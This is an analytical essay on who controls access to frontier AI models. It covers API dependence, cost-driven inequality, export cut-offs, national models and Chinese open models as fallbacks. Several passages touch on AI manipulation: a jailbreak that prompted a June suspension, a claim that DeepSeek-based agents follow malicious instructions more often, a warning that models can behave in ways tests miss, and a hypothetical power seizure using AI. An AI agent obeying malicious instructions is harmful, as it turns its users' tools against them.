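People can use a model without being sure of keeping it. People who can keep it may be unable to change it, for example by retraining it on their own data. Even people who can use, keep and change a model may have no say in how the lab builds its next one. The table applies these four tests to the main kinds of user.

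| | Use it | Keep using it | Change it | Have a say in how the lab builds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | Yes, within safeguards and usage limits | Only while the lab allows it | No, beyond giving it instructions | No, except by complaining or leaving |
| Company building on an API | Yes, as much as it can pay for | Only while the lab and the US government allow it | A little, if the lab offers retraining | Little, unless it is a very large customer |
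| Holder of open weights | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | Yes | No |
| US government | Mostly, though a lab may insist on guardrails | Mostly, because it has power over the labs | Indirectly, by demanding safeguards | Some, through laws and pressure |
| Foreign government | Yes, if the lab and Washington allow it | Only while they allow it | Rarely, unless the model is open | Little, unless it controls a large market |

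Companies that build products on someone else's model have the most to lose if it changes or disappears. When OpenAI changed how programs connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe a kind of power they call "weaponized interdependence". As TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* summarises their argument, whoever runs a hub that everyone needs, such as the SWIFT network for payment messages, can watch the traffic and cut users off. A lab that hosts a popular model can do both, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that a government can force a lab to cut people off.

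### What users gain from a service they don't control

OpenAI promises in its principles to spread power over superintelligence instead of leaving it with a few companies. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* objects that Altman leaves out another possibility, a market with many competing providers. If decentralisation only means that everyone can use advanced AI, OpenAI can claim to be decentralising power while remaining the central provider. The Decoder also doubts the promise of democratic decisions about AI, because labs spend millions on lobbying.

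However, users gain real abilities even from a service they don't control. A tenant who uses a model to defeat an eviction keeps the flat even if OpenAI later closes the account, and a small company keeps the software that a model helped it write. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that countries without frontier labs can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

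There is also an economic reason for optimism. Companies that produce a general-purpose technology often capture only a small share of its benefits, and AI companies selling similar models may undercut one another, as *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* points out. Recent prices fit this argument. On November 9, Anthropic set the price of Fable 5.2 at 20% below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists at the same price as Fable 5.2.

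This reply is convincing for most everyday uses, but it depends on competition between providers, which The Decoder says Altman left out. A provider with no competitors could charge far more and set whatever rules it liked. The reply is also weaker when the user's opponent is the provider. A tenant can safely use ChatGPT against a landlord, but a newspaper using it to investigate OpenAI would be relying on a tool that OpenAI can monitor and switch off.

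Customers may also find it hard to switch to another company's model. Brookings cites research that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. By these figures, closed models bring in about six times as much money per unit of use as open models. Brookings blames lock-in, where applications come to depend on one company's features. But some customers may be paying for better models, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

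### The same model on different budgets

Franzen reports that Fable 5.2, at its High setting, cost an average of $6.72 per task on one test of coding work. At that rate, a freelance programmer with $200 a month can buy about 30 tasks, while a firm with $200,000 can buy about 30,000.

The programmer and the firm have an equal right to buy the model, and any single answer should be equally good for both. This equality is most of what matters for a contract or a tax question, where one good answer is enough. It matters much less when most attempts fail and one success is valuable, such as in searching for a drug or a flaw in a rival's software. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

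| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a success in 30 attempts | Chance of a success in 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 95% |

This calculation assumes that the firm can recognise a success with little effort. If people have to check every result, the firm also needs a large staff to benefit from its 30,000 attempts.

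Buyers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price, and that speed could decide who files a patent first. But spending more on one task doesn't always improve the result. Fable scored lower at its Max setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the cheaper Xhigh setting. A rich buyer's advantage therefore comes mainly from running many tasks at once.

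Subscriptions could narrow the gap. If a $200 Claude subscription still buys $8,000 worth of tokens, as SemiAnalysis estimated in June, the programmer could run almost 1,200 tasks. A firm paying API prices would then run about 25 times as many tasks as the programmer, instead of 1,000 times as many. But the lab can end that discount at any time.

Rich firms could always hire more people than a freelancer could, so AI didn't create this inequality, and the freelancer may gain proportionally more from AI by getting help they couldn't afford before. But a firm has to find, train and manage a thousand more programmers, whereas it mostly needs money and available chips to add a thousand AI agents. Equal access to a model may leave people better off and still widen the gap between them. Leicht fears the end of "the Andy Warhol era of AI access", an allusion to Warhol's remark that a president and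 a poor man drink the same Coke.

### Countries without a frontier lab

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). Countries that can't build frontier models must either depend on foreign ones or use weaker ones.

Leicht expects access to divide countries into "frontier haves and have-nots". In his forecast from May, a new model goes first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to companies that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else gets it months later, often through limited products and without enough tokens to use it well. He expects security fears and scarce chips to drive these restrictions at first. But he thinks that once Washington controls access, it will use that control in other disputes, much as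 it brought food safety standards into technology talks with Britain.

Events since May support only part of this. The US government did cut off foreigners' access in June, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to do so again. But Anthropic went ahead with plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and Fable 5.2 went on general sale in November.

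Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. He sees the June order as a hasty response to a jailbreak and notes that the White House has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies. But he also reports that the EU's top digital official made guaranteed access his main request in Washington and got nothing. Reiners is probably right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its model is harmed whatever the motive. The June order also cut off Americans. If labs could reliably check citizenship, Washington could cut off only foreigners, which would make such an order easier to issue.

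In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht describes three levels of risk to an importing country, each needing a different defence. A supplier may overcharge, which a country can resist by making it easy to switch suppliers. It may ration supply when chips are short, so a country should buy from several places. It may also cut the country off entirely, and for that case Leicht recommends secure domestic systems for the most sensitive uses and a weaker allied model, such as one from France's Mistral, as a reserve.

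Leicht's main proposal is to trade data centres for access. A country offers a site and cheap energy, and the lab promises in its contract to sell the same models there as in the United States. If the lab breaks the promise, it is left with an expensive data centre and no electricity. American companies with money at stake also have a reason to lobby against any export restrictions Washington wants to impose. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to build a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could probably get such a deal.

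The plan makes sense because labs are short of chips, but nobody had tested it when he gave the interview. He said that neither the UAE's data-centre agreements nor Norway's included such a guarantee. The guarantee would cover only models on general sale in America. For restricted models like Mythos, he thinks allies would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on ties to China. Cutting the power would also harm the country making the threat if its hospitals rely on the same data centre. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* warns Australia not to mistake data centres on its soil for sovereignty, since it would still depend on the United States for the models.

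### Models that a country controls

Supporters of national models, including developers in Japan, want control over the model, the data it uses and the feedback that improves it. A country with that control could adapt the model to its own language and laws, and no foreign company could withdraw it.

A model can be useful without being the best in the world. In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater reported results on six document-sorting tasks that its investment staff consider easy. The best commercial models scored below 80% even with instructions written by Bridgewater's experts, apparently because the experts couldn't put all of their judgement into words. An open model from Alibaba, retrained on examples the experts had labelled, scored 84.7% at about a fourteenth of the running cost. A tax office or court might get similar results on routine work, but six narrow tasks at one firm are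 little evidence of how well such a model would handle a new cyberattack.

A model that matched the frontier in every area would cost far more. Leicht estimates that it would take a coalition of wealthy democracies about $500 billion over four years, and considers such a model the only sure protection if frontier models matter as much as some people expect. AMC Insights (2026) suggests starting with a few countries and expanding later. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon power and researchers. Leicht would start as large as possible, because he expects a small project to fall behind while using up money and political support. He also worries that governments will force officials and companies to use weak national models. A government can avoid this danger by paying for a national model without requiring anyone to use it.

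### Chinese open models as a fallback

Many companies already have a cheaper alternative to depending on a frontier lab. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's open Qwen models by March, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation of American firms that use Chinese open models. The firms chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

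IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It also reports that neither company has paid the Chinese developers.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with the House committee on China, compares these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees warn that a model can behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that companies can rename it and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from. *Red Lines* adds that AI agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more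 likely to follow malicious instructions than American ones. This matters much more for an agent that reads emails from strangers and can make payments than for a model that only summarises support calls.

The objection that customer data will flow to China is weaker when a company runs the model on its own servers, and the committees accept that American hosting greatly reduces this risk. They also point to attacks on South Korean banks by someone using a DeepSeek model, but that attacker would have had the same model even if Airbnb had never used Qwen. The attacks are a reason to worry about publishing such models, but they are little evidence of whether companies can use them safely.

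*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, records of which models each product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The records would be useful whatever one thinks of China, because a company can't replace a model it doesn't know it has.

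A downloaded model is a better fallback than an API account because its Chinese developer can't take it back. But developers can stop publishing new models. The committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to review the strongest models before release and keep the most sensitive ones in China. The shortest recent estimate of open models' lag is three months, which would grow to 15 months if no better open model appeared for a year.

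The harm from losing access to a model depends on the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the "frontier premium". Airbnb could probably answer its guests with an ageing model for years, but a security agency facing attackers with newer models could not wait that long. Replacing a model also takes time, and DoorDash estimated six months for one that it had built into a larger system. A fallback is therefore much more useful if an organisation has already tested its important systems with it.

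### How far wide access limits concentration

Wide access is most effective against a concentration of ability. If customers have nearly the same model as a lab's staff, the lab can't keep the gains in science, business and security to itself, and outsiders can check much of what the lab claims about its technology. Cheap access also helps people who could never have trained or even run a model themselves.

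Wide access does much less to counter a concentration of control, and may make it worse. A lab could serve a billion people and still decide alone what the model refuses to do for them. Each new customer also brings the lab more revenue for chips, and often builds something that would be expensive to move to another provider.

The power to cut off access would matter most if people had to resist the lab itself or the government that oversees it. If a lab's leaders tried to use AI to seize power, opponents could use the same model to organise against them, but only until the lab closed their accounts. They could then turn to competing labs whose leaders weren't part of the attempt, but a government could order all the labs in its country to cut people off. Open-weight models would keep working, though opponents would need their own chips and would probably have an older model than the lab's.
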